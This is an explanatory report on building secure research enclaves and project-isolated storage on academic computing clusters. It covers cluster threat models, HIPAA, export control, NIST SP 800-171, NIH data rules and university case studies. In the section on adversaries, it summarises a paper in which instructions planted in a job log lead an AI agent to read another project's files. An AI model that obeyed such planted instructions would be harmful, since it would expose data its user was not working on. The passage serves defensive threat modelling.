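# Secure research enclaves and project-isolated storage on academic computing clusters

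## What a research enclave is and why shared clusters need one

A research enclave is a segregated computing environment where a university or laboratory keeps data that it may not put on its open systems. It usually holds patient records, export-controlled designs, human genomes or datasets under restrictive licences. An enclave has its own storage, its own processors or a reserved share of them, a list of authorised users, and some check on any data that leaves. Most enclaves are built on or beside a cluster, a collection of networked computers (nodes) that a whole research community shares, because tasks such as analysing ten thousand genomes need the cluster's many processors. But clusters are designed for sharing, and much of what makes them fast and cheap also lets users, and especially administrators, see other people's work.

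### One job on an ordinary cluster

*High-Performance Computing Security*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides a cluster into zones for access, management, computation and storage (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024). A single job, such as a doctoral student's simulation of how a drug molecule binds to a protein, uses all four.

She begins on a login node, the machine where users sign in, edit files and submit jobs. Dozens of other people may be on it at once. By default, any of them can list the programs she is running, with the command line of each, as Prout, Reuther and colleagues explain in *HPC with Enhanced User Separation* (2024), which describes the supercomputing centre at MIT Lincoln Laboratory. Command lines often contain file names, and careless users type passwords into them. If her program opens a network port, others may be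 able to connect to it. Root, the machine's administrator account, can normally read the memory of every program on the node and every file that the node can reach.

She then submits a short script requesting, for example, four nodes for six hours. The scheduler, often Slurm, places the request in a queue and starts the job when nodes become free. Most schedulers show the whole queue to every user. An entry can include her user name and the job's name, command and working directory, and a rival group could guess from a descriptive directory name which protein she is working on. The scheduler also needs high privileges because it starts programs under other users' names, and an intruder who takes it over can do the same.

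She may again be sharing a machine with other users when her simulation runs, since the default settings let several users' jobs share one compute node. Any user on the node can look in the temporary directories and see the names of her files, even when they cannot read the contents. Graphics processors (GPUs) do not clear their memory between jobs, so unless the centre wipes it, the next user can find data from her job. *Dalek* (2025) describes a cluster where users can sign in only to nodes they have reserved, which keeps others out, but files stay in the local scratch space after the job ends. Root on the node can read all of this, including any data that her program has decrypted to work on.

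Throughout, the job reads from and writes to a parallel file system, such as Lustre or IBM Storage Scale, which spreads storage over many servers and is visible from every node. A file's owner chooses who else may read it, and on most clusters the operating system on the reader's node enforces that choice. The storage servers rely on the nodes to enforce it correctly. Guo and colleagues conclude that a rogue machine able to mount the file system would have complete control of all its data. They also warn that root access on one compute node may, depending on configuration, be equivalent to root access on every system in the cluster.

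### Why the openness suits most research, and whom it does not suit

This openness does not harm most projects. Climate model output, for example, contains no patient data, and its owners generally want colleagues to read it. A member of staff has usually vouched for each account, and users caught snooping can lose theirs. *Protecting sensitive research data and meeting researchers needs* (DeLong, Ingham and colleagues, 2017), an account of Duke University's protected network, traces the openness of campus networks partly to history and partly to a commitment to open science.

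Sharing nodes also saves money, because running several users' jobs on one node gets more work from the same hardware. A node reserved for a single job stands partly idle when the job is small. Some protections also slow the machines. Prout and colleagues report that the patches for Spectre and Meltdown, two processor flaws, reduce performance by 15 to 40 per cent.

A centre can still tighten security considerably while keeping a shared cluster. Lincoln Laboratory hides users' programs and queue entries from one another, gives each node to one user at a time, wipes GPUs between jobs and allows file sharing only within approved project groups. Prout and colleagues say these measures have made sponsors much more confident that a mistyped command will not expose their data to every user. This is the operators' own judgement and is not based on measurement, but it is plausible. They acknowledge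 remaining gaps, such as visible file names in common temporary directories and some direct traffic between nodes.

Even a cluster of this kind does not meet the requirements of some data suppliers. A hospital needs to know who can read its records, and on a shared cluster that includes every administrator and anyone who gains administrator privileges. A defence sponsor may have to exclude both users and administrators by nationality. Genome repository operators often want the data to stay in place. *Communicating clearly about data sharing in genomics* lists download restrictions, strict access controls and logs of user activity among the typical features of the environments that hold such data. An ordinary cluster, by contrast, has data transfer nodes built to move files in and out quickly, often by a route that avoids the campus firewall.

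Suppliers will also want to know what happened after a break-in, and the recent record on this is poor. In November 2026, intruders reached Fugaku, Japan's best-known supercomputer, through a public status dashboard. They got to servers that held login credentials, and 4,222 users may be affected, according to TechRadar's *Japanese supercomputer hit by suspected cyberattack*. The operator, RIKEN, found no evidence that research datasets had leaked, but it had not established what information did leave. Tom's Hardware's *Japan’s most powerful supercomputer may have been hacked* lists research files among the things possibly taken. South Africa's national academic cluster went offline after a breach in May 2026 that affected credentials and authentication keys, again with no evidence of harm to research data, according to The Citizen's *Cybersecurity breach forces SA’s supercomputer offline*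 (2026).

A much larger theft may have taken place in China. Yee (2026), in *A hacker has allegedly breached one of China's supercomputers*, reports that a seller claims to have more than 10 petabytes of data, including defence documents, from a centre in Tianjin that serves over 6,000 clients. Experts who saw samples thought they were genuine, but CNN could not verify where the data came from. The confirmed cases therefore involve only stolen credentials and lost computing time. Still, "no evidence of disclosure" is weak assurance for a hospital if the operator cannot tell what data left its system.

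### Enclave, boundary and trusted research environment

The enclave answers these suppliers by shrinking the set of machines and people that they have to trust. The University of Nebraska's *Controlled Research Enclave* gives a fair idea of what belongs in one: protected health information (PHI), which is identifiable health information under the US privacy law HIPAA; controlled unclassified information (CUI), which is government information that is not secret but that its holders must safeguard; export-controlled research; and identifiable data on human subjects. Public manuscripts and ordinary research data stay outside. This matters for cost, because work inside an enclave is slower and every dataset that enters without need makes the enclave bigger. (Chip makers also use the word "enclave" for a protected region inside a processor, which is a different thing.)

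Every enclave has a boundary, the documented line between the systems, people and networks that its rules cover and those they do not. People are easy to overlook when drawing this line. An administrator with root access to the enclave's storage servers is inside the boundary regardless of her position in the organisation, and so is the machine she uses to manage those servers.

Project-isolated storage is storage that only the approved members and jobs of one project can mount, read or decrypt. An enclave needs it because its users are not all entitled to the same data. Permission to study diabetes records does not entitle a team to use a cancer registry held in the same enclave. According to EPCC's *Trusted Research Environments*, Edinburgh's supercomputing centre isolates each "safe haven" from the others, and the safe haven's owner decides who may enter which project.

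A trusted research environment (TRE) is the British and European name for an enclave in which researchers analyse sensitive data without taking copies away. *What is the patient re-identification risk* compares it to a reference library, rather than a lending library that posts books out. In British health research, *Trusted Research*, from HDR UK, the national institute for health data science, dates the decisive turn away from releasing data to a 2020 green paper. American enclaves for government contract data do not always work this way, since a contractor may have to deliver files to the sponsor, but they also need a rule for what may leave the enclave.

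### The Five Safes

Isolation does not determine whether a project is appropriate or a researcher is competent, and DeLong and colleagues say that technical controls alone do not meet all the requirements. To cover the other requirements, British TREs use the Five Safes, a framework that began at the Office for National Statistics (ONS). According to the UK Data Service's *What is the Five Safes framework*, the ONS and other data providers developed it in the 2010s. *The Five Safes*, the framework's website, lists one question under each heading and says data services should consider all five together. The controls in the table come from *The Five Safes Framework* by UK LLC, which runs a TRE for data from long-running population studies.

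| Heading | Question | One control at UK LLC |
|---|---|---|
| Safe people | Will the users handle the data properly? | Every researcher must hold ONS accreditation |
| Safe projects | Is this use lawful, ethical and sensible? | A panel of members of the public reviews each application, alongside UK LLC and the studies |
| Safe settings | Does the facility limit misuse and mistakes? | Internet access from inside the environment is limited |
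| Safe data | Could the data themselves identify someone? | The data contain no names, dates of birth or free text |
| Safe outputs | Do the results disclose anything? | Two teams check every statistical output before release |

HDR UK's *Five Safe Framework* treats the Five Safes as adjustable controls, where more of one can make up for less of another. For example, a TRE that must admit detailed records can be stricter about outputs. *Not fit for Purpose* (2020), a critique of the framework's use by governments in Australia, New Zealand and Britain, argues that it offers little confidence that data sharing follows best practice or serves the public interest. The objection is fair against anyone who presents the Five Safes as proof of safety. They are a good list of places to put controls, but they set no minimum for any of them, so the minimum has to come from the law, contract or standard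 that governs the data.

### Three adversaries

Whether a security control is worthwhile depends on whom it is meant to stop. Most decisions about an enclave need to consider only three kinds of adversary: a careless authorised user, another user of the same cluster, and an intruder who has gained root access. File permissions, which control who may read a file, protect against only one of these, and only partially.

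A careless authorised user can expose data she has permission to read, by copying a table to her laptop or by opening a directory to the whole cluster because a colleague could not get in. AI agents add a new form of this problem. *Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior* (Li, 2026) considers a researcher who asks an agent to find out why a job in one project failed. Somebody has planted instructions in the log, and the agent follows them and reads files from a second project to which the researcher also belongs. The operating system records only a permitted user reading permitted files. The paper sets out a threat model but reports no attack rates, so how often this happens is unknown. Both problems require controls outside the permission system: limits on where data can go, checks on outputs, and access that covers one task or project at a time.

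File permissions stop users of a shared cluster from opening each other's files, provided every owner sets them correctly and the nodes enforce them. Even then, users can still see each other's queue entries, file names and any data left in GPU memory. Expecting every owner to set permissions correctly is a lot to ask on a system with hundreds of users, so Lincoln Laboratory took part of that choice away from them.

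File permissions do nothing against an intruder who has become root, because root can override them. In the spring of 2026, becoming root was easy. The University of Toronto's *“Copy Fail” Linux kernel LPE and container escape* describes a flaw, present in most versions of Linux since 2017, that let an ordinary user gain root with a short program that was already public. On 7 May, OSG's *ZERODAY Important Linux Dirty Frag, CopyFail2 Local Privilege Escalation (LPE) Vulnerabilities* (2026) warned research computing sites of two more public exploits with the same effect and no patch. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Cybersecurity Announcement* concerns another, which a researcher discovered two days later.

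Such an intruder can use someone else's account. In May 2020 attackers used researchers' stolen logins to move between academic clusters in Britain, Germany and Switzerland, and at least a dozen organisations had to disable systems, as Silicon UK reported in *Supercomputers Across Europe Shut Down After Crypto-Mining Attacks*. The attackers wanted processors to mine cryptocurrency, but they could have read a project's files with a stolen login from that project, or every project's files with root access. An enclave that shares nodes and administrators with the rest of the cluster has the same weakness, however carefully its owners set the permissions.

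### The order of the work

The university first finds out which rules bind the dataset, since they determine who may access it and what proof the supplier will want. Next it chooses where the enclave will run, which determines how much of the open cluster's root-access problem it inherits. It then isolates storage by project, followed by computation and the network, because encrypted storage achieves little if the wrong administrator can access the node that decrypts the files. Ingress and egress, the movement of data in and results out, need their own controls and reviewers. The last step is to show that the controls work, though staff have to collect the evidence from the first day. A laboratory that wants to hold the weights of an AI model, the learned numbers that make up the trained system, can start from the same sequence, but it has to ask at each step whether a method made for records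 about people also suits a file that is valuable because it can be run.

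## Finding out which rules bind a dataset

The rules that bind a dataset come partly from the contract, grant award or access agreement that accompanies it and partly from the laws behind that document. These rules are seldom all listed in one place, but university staff can find most of them by asking four questions in order: who supplied the data, under what agreement or award, about whom or what, and who may see them.

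The first question is who supplied the data, because some laws bind only particular organisations. A blood-test result in a hospital's files is protected health information, while the same result in the files of a psychology laboratory that recruited its own volunteers may not be. The legal document under which the data was transferred can also impose a standard that no statute requires. Export control depends on what the information describes, whoever holds it. The answers to these questions usually settle most of who may see the data, though a supplier can always add its own restrictions.

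UFIT Research Computing, which runs the University of Florida's clusters, publishes a table that matches types of data to rules and machines. Several rows of the table below come from it. NIST SP 800-171 is the US standard for protecting CUI outside federal systems, and NIST SP 800-53 is the longer catalogue of controls for federal systems.

| What the dataset is | Rules that usually apply | Main demand on the system |
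|---|---|---|
| Identifiable records from a hospital, clinic or health insurer | HIPAA | Safeguards chosen after a risk analysis |
| Unclassified information that a federal contract identifies as CUI | NIST SP 800-171, through the contract | Every requirement in the applicable revision |
| Technical information about weapons or sensitive commercial technology | ITAR or EAR | No access for some or all foreign persons without a licence |
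| Human genomes from a federal health repository | The repository's access agreement | NIST SP 800-171, and no institutions in six countries |
| Medicare or Medicaid records | The federal agency's own security policy | NIST SP 800-53, Moderate baseline |
| Student records | FERPA, the US student privacy law | At Florida, the same certified cluster as for health records |

A dataset can fall under several rows at once, and some rows do not require an enclave. The University of Florida allows health records and genomes on its shared cluster, HiPerGator. HITRUST, a body that certifies information security, has assessed that cluster. The university keeps a separate enclave, HiPerGator-RV, for CUI and most export-controlled work. It warns that users are responsible for some of the controls on the shared cluster, so the certificate gives little protection to a group that ignores the procedures.

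### Health records and HIPAA

HIPAA binds "covered entities" and their business associates. National Law Review's *Client Alert* lists the covered entities as health plans, health care clearinghouses, and providers that conduct standard transactions electronically. Business associates are vendors that handle PHI for covered entities, including cloud hosts. A university that owns a hospital can declare itself a "hybrid entity", so that HIPAA binds only the parts that do or support health care work. A computing centre that stores the hospital's records is one of those parts. If the centre belongs to a different university, the two institutions need a business associate agreement. Florida tells outside faculty to expect that to take time.

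A hospital can also release records to a researcher for her own study, with the patients' written authorisation or a waiver from an ethics or privacy board. Receiving records this way does not make her a business associate. Unless she works for a covered entity, the agreement she signed governs her copy and HIPAA no longer does, even if HIPAA still governs another researcher's identical copy.

Where HIPAA applies, its Security Rule governs electronic PHI. The administrative safeguards include a risk analysis, a named security official, staff training and a contingency plan. The physical safeguards control access to machine rooms, workstations and discarded disks. The technical safeguards include unique user identities, audit logs, authentication, and protection against tampering and interception.

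Some of the detailed specifications are "required" and others are "addressable". An organisation adopts an addressable specification if it is reasonable and appropriate. Otherwise, it records its reasons and uses an equivalent measure where that is reasonable. Encryption of stored data is addressable, so a centre whose parallel file system cannot encrypt may still comply, provided it honestly assesses in its risk analysis who could read the disks.

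In January 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) proposed to abolish this distinction and make every specification mandatory. According to Mondaq's *Final Action On HIPAA Security Rule Modifications Now Projected For July 2027*, the proposal would also bring in:

- expanded requirements for encryption and multi-factor authentication
- an inventory of equipment and a map of the network
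- vulnerability scans every six months, and penetration tests and a compliance audit every year
- yearly written verification that business associates have certain technical safeguards in place

HHS had projected a final rule for May 2026, but it now classes the revision as a "long-term action" and projects July 2027. People have described a different HHS rule, published in November 2026, as a security update, which has caused some confusion. That rule amends the Privacy Rule, for example by halving the time providers have to answer patients' requests for records, and National Law Review confirms that it does not change the Security Rule. The existing safeguards therefore remain the law. Even so, a centre buying storage to run for five years would be unwise to choose a system without encryption, because the proposal could take effect in that time.

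Two kinds of research data carry fewer restrictions. A limited dataset omits names, street addresses, record numbers and other direct identifiers, but may keep dates, ages, towns and postcodes. It is still PHI, but the hospital may release it without patients' authorisation if the recipient signs a data use agreement (DUA) that sets out the permitted uses and users, requires appropriate safeguards, and forbids identifying or contacting anyone. De-identified data fall outside HIPAA. A hospital can de-identify data either by removing 18 listed kinds of identifier, provided it does not know of a way to identify people from what remains, or by having an expert determine that the risk of identification is very small.

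HIPAA's list of 18 identifiers does not name genomes, and lawyers disagree about whether its final item, any other unique identifying characteristic, includes them. The main US supplier of genomes expects submitters to de-identify their data but still controls access to it. De-identifying a dataset settles only whether HIPAA applies, so other rules may still restrict its use.

### Export control

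The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover defence articles and the technical data needed to design, make or operate them. The Commerce Department administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover items with both civil and military uses and the technology behind them. Simulations of a missile fin may well fall under one of these sets of regulations, but patient records almost never do.

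Under both sets of regulations, revealing controlled technical information to a foreign person inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's country and may need a licence. US citizens, permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum are not foreign persons. The EAR use a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence, while the ITAR count every citizenship the person holds or has ever held. If an engineer was born in Iran and is now Canadian, giving her EAR technology would be an export to Canada, but giving her ITAR data would also be an export to Iran, for which the State Department's policy is to refuse licences.

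These rules apply to administrators as well as researchers. Both departments define a release as something that reveals the technical data, so a foreign administrator who can open a file has not received an export until she opens it. But the university is responsible if she does, and root access lets her read files without leaving a trustworthy record. In practice, an enclave for ITAR data needs either administrators who are US persons or a design that prevents administrators from reading the data. Florida registers many such projects under a technology control plan, a document that names the people who may have access and describes how the team will keep everyone else out.

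Most university science is exempt from these export controls under the fundamental research exclusion. Results in science and engineering that researchers ordinarily publish and share broadly are not subject to the EAR and count as public under the ITAR. The exclusion applies only while the university accepts no restriction on publishing. The university loses it by accepting a clause that lets the sponsor veto papers, and can lose it in government-funded work by accepting specific controls on who may access the results. A short sponsor review does not forfeit the exclusion if its only purpose is to catch patentable ideas or the sponsor's own proprietary information.

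The exclusion also covers only what the research produces. If a company lends a laboratory its controlled turbine design, the design stays controlled even if the laboratory intends to publish everything it learns. An open project can therefore have a restricted input, and only that input and any files that reveal it have to go into the enclave. The contracts office needs to tell the computing centre about such clauses before anyone signs, because a single clause can mean that the whole project has to move off the open cluster.

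Both sets of regulations have an exemption for encrypted data. Sending or storing unclassified technical information is not an export if it is protected by end-to-end encryption of an approved strength and nobody deliberately stores it in Russia or any of the listed embargoed countries. "End-to-end" means that the data stay encrypted from the sender to the intended recipient, and that no third party, including the storage provider, can decrypt them. The exemption helps with backups and commercial storage but not with computation, because anyone with root access can still read whatever a job has decrypted.

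### CUI and NIST SP 800-171

The federal agency uses the National Archives' register to decide what counts as CUI, and normally tells the university through the contract. The register includes export-controlled information. For this data, the university has to meet the nationality rules separately from the security standard, NIST SP 800-171, because the standard contains no citizenship test.

Revision 2 of the standard has 110 requirements, many of them broad, in 14 families that range from access control and audit to physical protection and incident response. The first requirement limits system access to authorised users. UNT System (2025), the administration of the University of North Texas system, specifies in its own version that access must also match the transactions and functions each user may carry out. Another requirement, especially relevant to shared clusters, is that the organisation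 must prevent unintended transfer of information through shared system resources. On an ordinary cluster, uncleared GPU memory or readable files left in scratch space would breach it.

NIST published revision 3 of SP 800-171 in May 2024, with 97 requirements in 17 families. That is fewer requirements than in revision 2 but not necessarily less work, because NIST merged some requirements into others and added families on planning, buying systems and services, and supply chains. Revision 3 also leaves some details for the agency or the organisation to specify, including the types of cryptography, whereas revision 2 requires federally validated cryptography.

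According to CASC (2025), a coalition of academic computing centres, the standard until recently mainly affected universities with Defense Department and NASA contracts, which have had to comply since 2018. The Defense Department still holds contractors to revision 2, and UNT names that revision for work under CMMC, the department's certification scheme. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most academic medical research in the United States, points its data users to revision 3. A university with both kinds of sponsor must therefore satisfy both revisions, and it is sensible to write one set of controls that does so.

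### NIH controlled-access data

NIH repositories hold genomes, brain scans and clinical data from millions of research participants. The best known is dbGaP, the Database of Genotypes and Phenotypes. Researchers get access through an agreement, and NIH's *Controlled-Access Data Repository Guidebook* (2025) describes the standard process and terms.

The applicant must be a permanent employee at the level of a professor or senior researcher. Postdocs, graduate students and laboratory technicians cannot apply, but they can work on the data under someone who has. An official with authority to bind the university also signs the application. It includes the research objectives, study design and analysis plan, along with an explanation of how the project fits any limits on the data's use. An NIH committee reviews the application, and the university must renew approval after at most 12 months. A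 collaborator at another institution must file a matching request or co-sign the first one with her own institution.

Several of the terms affect how a university designs storage. Users may not identify or contact participants with the data, "either alone or in concert with any other information". They may not pass the data to anyone outside the approved request, and NIH has extended this concern to generative models trained on the data. They must report a breach within 24 hours of identifying it and send a detailed written report within three business days. At the end of the project they must destroy every copy, in any format, unless a law, regulation or government policy requires them to keep it. If the professor moves to another university, the first university must make sure the project is closed, and she needs a new approval. To meet these terms, an enclave needs a way to find every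 copy of a project's data, including those in backups.

NIH's best practices for users (2024) require everyone holding controlled-access data to protect them in line with NIST SP 800-171. Users outside the United States who cannot do so may rely on the international standards ISO/IEC 27001 and 27002 instead. The requirement took effect for genomic data on 25 January 2025 (Emory University, *Securing NIH Controlled-Access Genomic Data*). It applies under the agreement, whether or not anyone has labelled the genomes controlled unclassified information (CUI). COGR, an association of research universities, reports in its *Summary of Recent Updates to the NIH Genomic Data Sharing Policy* (2025) that NIH refused its request for more time but said that institutions could deviate from individual controls in some circumstances.

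A university can also attest to compliance with 800-171 while it still has gaps to close. ABCD Study's *NIST Attestation Language* (2026), for a large study of adolescent brain development, counts an institution as compliant if it has a plan of action and milestones, a dated list of known gaps and how it will close them. A university with neither compliance nor a plan can still have access, but its researchers must analyse the data inside the repository's own computing environment and may not download anything. For a small group this may be the better choice anyway, since it avoids building an enclave for one dataset.

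Universities have responded to the same requirement in different ways. Florida accepts NIH genomes on its shared cluster. Virginia Tech's *Accessing NIH Controlled-Access Datasets* names two approved environments, an enclave and a biomedical cluster, and allows access only from university-managed devices. WashU's *NIST SP 800-171 Compliance for Controlled-Access Data Security* rules out the university's Box, Azure, AWS and Google Cloud environments. The rules can also affect routine cluster work. University of Kentucky's *Extracted Questions and Answers from NIH Security Best Practices* (2025) says that Docker images, the packaged software that many researchers download and run, need vulnerability scans before they handle the data.

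A separate notice, NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025), bars institutions located in China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela from the repositories and their data as of 4 April 2025. An NIH spokesperson told Fierce Biotech (*NIH blocks researchers in China, Russia and other countries from multiple databases*) that the bar applied to "researchers and institutions located in countries of concern" and ended their current projects. Both statements define the bar by location, and neither mentions the citizenship of staff at American universities.

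In September 2025 NIH issued standards for the repositories themselves in notice NOT-OD-25-159 (NIH, 2025). They apply to repositories that NIH supports, that provide long-term storage or access for research, and that have federal employees review requests in advance. Jacobs (2026), in *NIH Controlled-Access Data Repository Security and Operational Standards*, says that NIH staff had identified more than 40 candidates. A university enclave that only holds working copies is not a candidate.

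The repositories have the heavier burden. NIH (2024) holds them to the Moderate baseline of NIST SP 800-53, and they must log the user, data, address and number of bytes for each download. A repository that cannot comply can suspend access, move its data to another repository, or ask NIH to remove particular datasets from controlled access, though NIH will not consider this for human genomes. The notice set deadlines of 1 November 2025 and 25 February 2026, but by April 2026 Jacobs was giving later dates of 1 April for the main security requirements and the autumn for the transparency requirements. The important change for users is that repositories must now write the 800-171 condition into all their agreements, including those for non-genomic data.

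In December 2025, NIH (2025) published a draft of a broader policy that lists 11 types of human data needing controlled access, including genomic and proteomic data, personal health data, individual clinical trial records, and images of the face or head. It would apply to new data from any NIH-supported research, and institutions would have to protect those data even if they never put them in a controlled repository. A laboratory that scans its own volunteers' heads would therefore have controlled data from the first day, even if it got no data from outside. The draft names NIST SP 800-171 as an example of a suitable standard for repositories, but sets no standard for a university that only stores the files. *FASEB Responds to Proposed NIH Controlled-Access Data Policy* (Randolph, 2026) reports that FASEB, a federation of biological research societies, asked NIH to clarify what institutions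 would have to do. Comments closed on 18 March 2026. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, in a list that runs to mid-November, still shows the proposal as under consideration, so it is not yet binding.

### A project under two agreements

Suppose a cardiology professor at an American university wants to study inherited heart disease. She will use 5,000 genomes from dbGaP and the records of 2,000 patients from a nearby hospital that is not part of the university. A postdoc, who is a Chinese citizen working at the university on a visa, will do most of the analysis.

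NIH supplies one dataset under an NIH access agreement. A covered entity supplies the other under a data use agreement (DUA) for a limited dataset, because the study needs admission dates and postcodes. Both datasets describe people and contain no information about controlled technology, so export control does not apply to them. The two agreements compare as follows.

| Point | NIH agreement | Hospital DUA | What the project should do |
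|---|---|---|---|
| Security | NIST SP 800-171 | Appropriate safeguards | Meet 800-171 for both |
| Users | People approved under the professor's request, renewed yearly | People whom the DUA names or describes | Admit only those whom both allow |
| Identifying patients | Forbidden, alone or with other data | Forbidden | Match no individuals across the two sets |
| Breaches | Notice in 24 hours, full report three business days later | Report to the hospital | Notify both within 24 hours |
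| End of project | Destroy all copies, with narrow exceptions | Whatever the DUA provides | Destroy the genomes and every table derived from individuals in them |

The postdoc's position makes him ineligible to apply for the genomes, so the professor applies and supervises him. His citizenship does not exclude him under NIH's notice, because his institution is in the United States. The Justice Department regulation behind the notice, 28 CFR Part 202, also treats anyone physically in the United States as a US person, except people the department has specifically designated. However, if he visits his family in Shanghai and logs in to check a computing job, he would be a researcher located in a country of concern. The enclave should refuse that connection, and the professor should warn him before he travels.

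Linking the datasets is a harder problem. The team can compare the hospital's patients with the dbGaP participants if they are different people. But if some patients also took part in a dbGaP study, matching them by age, dates and diagnosis would attach a genome to a person the hospital can name, which both agreements forbid. NIH makes an exception for the investigators who originally submitted the data and have ethics approval, but the professor is not one of them. She also could not warn a patient about a dangerous variant she had recognised this way, even if the hospital wanted her to.

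The agreements can also conflict over retention. If the DUA requires the professor to keep her analysis files for six years so that the hospital can audit them, NIH's terms still require her to destroy the genomes when the project closes. The exception covers only laws, regulations and government policies, not a promise to a hospital. The practical solution is to store the two sources separately and keep the code that joins them, so that staff can delete the joined table without losing the hospital's data. She should settle this with the hospital before signing.

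NIH's terms are stricter on nearly every row, but a third dataset could change that. If the same university also held ITAR data on missile components, the postdoc would need a licence to see them, and the State Department's policy is to refuse licences for China. The restriction would also apply to the staff who run the machines. If the university put both projects in one enclave under one team of administrators, the ITAR restriction would therefore limit who could administer the heart study.

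## Choosing where the enclave runs

A university can build an enclave as a separate cluster, bring its whole shared cluster up to the required standard, rent space in a commercial cloud, or use part of a national supercomputer. The choice largely determines who has root on the machines that process the data, how large a job researchers can run, and how much of the security work the university's own staff must do.

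CASC's *NIST SP 800-171* reports that more than half of the coalition's members have responded to NIH's security requirement by retrofitting an existing HIPAA environment. These are typically large research universities that do a lot of computing in genomics and generative AI. Retrofitting takes less time than building a new system, and CASC suggests that it may also cost less than the cloud. A HIPAA environment suits NIH data because it already has named users, audit logs and staff who know how to handle sensitive records. It is less suitable for export-controlled data because HIPAA doesn't restrict administrators' nationality.

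### Purdue's move from the cloud to its own cluster

Purdue University has run enclaves for CUI both in a commercial cloud and on its own hardware, which allows a fairly direct comparison. It built the first, the Research Environment for Encumbered Data (REED), in 2015 and 2016. Purdue was short of time and machine-room space, so it used AWS GovCloud, the part of Amazon's cloud meant for regulated American data. *Cloud to Ground Secured Computing* (Ellis, Route and colleagues, 2019) explains why the university later replaced REED with a local cluster called Weber.

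Cost was the main complaint about REED. On Purdue's ordinary clusters, researchers pay only for compute nodes, and the university pays for the building, the staff and the network. REED users paid an annual fee plus their project's cloud charges. Only one group used REED for high-performance computing, and its bill averaged nearly $4,500 a month. Other groups asked about GPUs, but none went ahead after seeing the cost estimates.

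REED was also awkward to use. Staff had to vet, document and install every software package individually, and two people had to approve each file transfer. Passwords expired every 60 days, and users who forgot to change them lost access. About 24 per cent of email threads with the support team were about password resets.

Purdue's Weber cluster sits in a data centre inside a shipping container, which only US persons on an access list may enter. It has its own firewalls, software repositories and configuration system, and Purdue's other clusters cannot reach its data. Users must be US persons named in a project's technology control plan. The cluster is small, with two login nodes and four compute nodes that have 112 processor cores between them. It had no GPU nodes when Ellis and colleagues described it, though they expected to add some if demand grew. Users do most of their work on the login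 nodes, and many only need to analyse some data and put tables and charts into a report for a sponsor.

The move halved what faculty paid and replaced variable monthly bills with a flat annual rate, which made it easier to budget for a grant. Administrators could reuse the tools they already had for Purdue's other clusters, and researchers found the same desktop and menus. But Purdue had to remove some services that those clusters offer, including browser-based access and the Globus file transfer service. Users disliked losing their other network connections while signed in. Windows sessions could take minutes to start because Weber has to copy and load a virtual machine of about 70 gigabytes, and some users found the programs sluggish even after startup.

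Purdue staff wrote this account from feedback sessions and support requests, and they had good reason to like the system they had built. The halved cost also covers only what faculty pay. The university subsidised REED heavily, and the paper does not give the university's total spending on either system. Still, the complaints about REED are specific, and most arise because it used metered billing while researchers expected to keep large files in storage and run long jobs unattended.

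### What a cloud enclave costs

CASC reports that several studies comparing on-site high-performance computing systems with cloud deployments found that the cloud cost three to eight times as much. It cites only one of them, a 2020 conference paper by Rajamohan and Settlage on cloud decisions in higher education, and does not say that any of them priced a secure enclave. The range is therefore a reasonable warning to a group that wants to train models or run large simulations. It is of little use to a group that mainly shares documents, for which CASC expects cloud costs to be manageable.

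Comparisons of this kind also depend on who pays. *Hidden Costs and Subsidies Complicate TCO*, a 2014 article in EDUCAUSE Review, put the cost of powering and cooling research computers at up to $60,000 a year for a single rack, and reported that the grants using them rarely paid it. Grants also paid federal indirect costs on cloud services but not on equipment. At an indirect rate of 50 per cent, $100,000 of servers would cost a grant $100,000, and $100,000 of cloud time would cost it $150,000. The campus cluster can therefore be much cheaper for a professor while saving the university less than she thinks. The computing centre should work out the cost to the grant and the cost to the university before it decides.

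The main advantage of the cloud is speed. CASC warns that an on-site system that complies with NIST SP 800-171 takes at least a year to plan, buy and set up. Cloud providers offer templates and ready-made components that shorten this work considerably. But the providers attest to only some of the controls, and the university still has to write the policies, train the users and monitor the system.

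North Carolina State University found that this remaining work needs permanent staff. According to NC State's *SURE provides safe haven for research*, the university developed its cloud enclave, the Secure University Research Environment, in 2018 and reached full compliance with NIST SP 800-171 in July 2021. A month earlier, it had lost the only member of its security staff who worked mainly on the enclave. Using the cloud had let the university avoid buying machines, but losing one employee could still put its compliance at risk. To fill the gap, it extended a contract with Deloitte, the consultancy it had hired to assess the system, and then created new positions. The enclave did not yet include high-performance computing, which the university planned to consider later.

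### Bringing a whole shared cluster up to the standard

The San Diego Supercomputer Center (SDSC) has taken nearly the opposite approach to Purdue's. In June 2026 it announced that its Triton Shared Computing Cluster, UC San Diego's campus research cluster, now supports work on NIH controlled-access data under NIST SP 800-171. *SDSC System Launches Secure Environment for NIH Controlled Access Data Research* (Bruch, 2026) reports that SDSC reviewed the security plan, controls and data handling across the entire cluster. Researchers can work with NIH data whether they pay for computing time as they use it or buy nodes within the cluster. Their campus security office must still provide the attestation that NIH requires.

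For a genomics group this is about as convenient as an enclave can be, since the group can keep working on a cluster it may already use. The drawback is that the security boundary is large. If it includes the whole cluster, it also includes all the administrators and login nodes, and a careless change made for an unrelated chemistry project can break a control that protects the genomes. Other users also share the cluster. Bruch does not describe how Triton separates jobs on controlled data from the rest, but the separation has to withstand Linux flaws like those of spring 2026, which let any ordinary user become root.

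SDSC's *Regulatory Compliance* recommends the Triton cluster for high-performance computing, GPU work and large-scale storage. For secure desktops, data platforms and hosted applications, SDSC offers Sherlock Cloud, an enclave on Amazon's cloud that also covers HIPAA and student records. Defence contracts that require CMMC level 2 go to a separate enclave on Microsoft's government cloud. SDSC thus pays for the cloud where an outside assessor may examine every component, and keeps the heavy computing on machines it owns. Other centres could sensibly do the same if only some of their sponsors may require such an assessment.

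### Private zones with shared processors

EPCC began building a new version of its Edinburgh safe havens in 2023 because users found the old one too restrictive for data science. EPCC (2024) describes the main component as a Private Project Zone, a set of virtual machines and networks on a physical server, behind its own virtual firewall. Each zone has three sub-networks: one for preparing project data, one for the projects themselves and one for managing outside connections. Every tenant, such as a health data service, gets at least one zone and can add more as it grows.

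The zones let tenants set different rules. One tenant can let its researchers download R and Python packages from public repositories, while another forbids it. A tenant can also impose stricter security than EPCC does on the environment as a whole.

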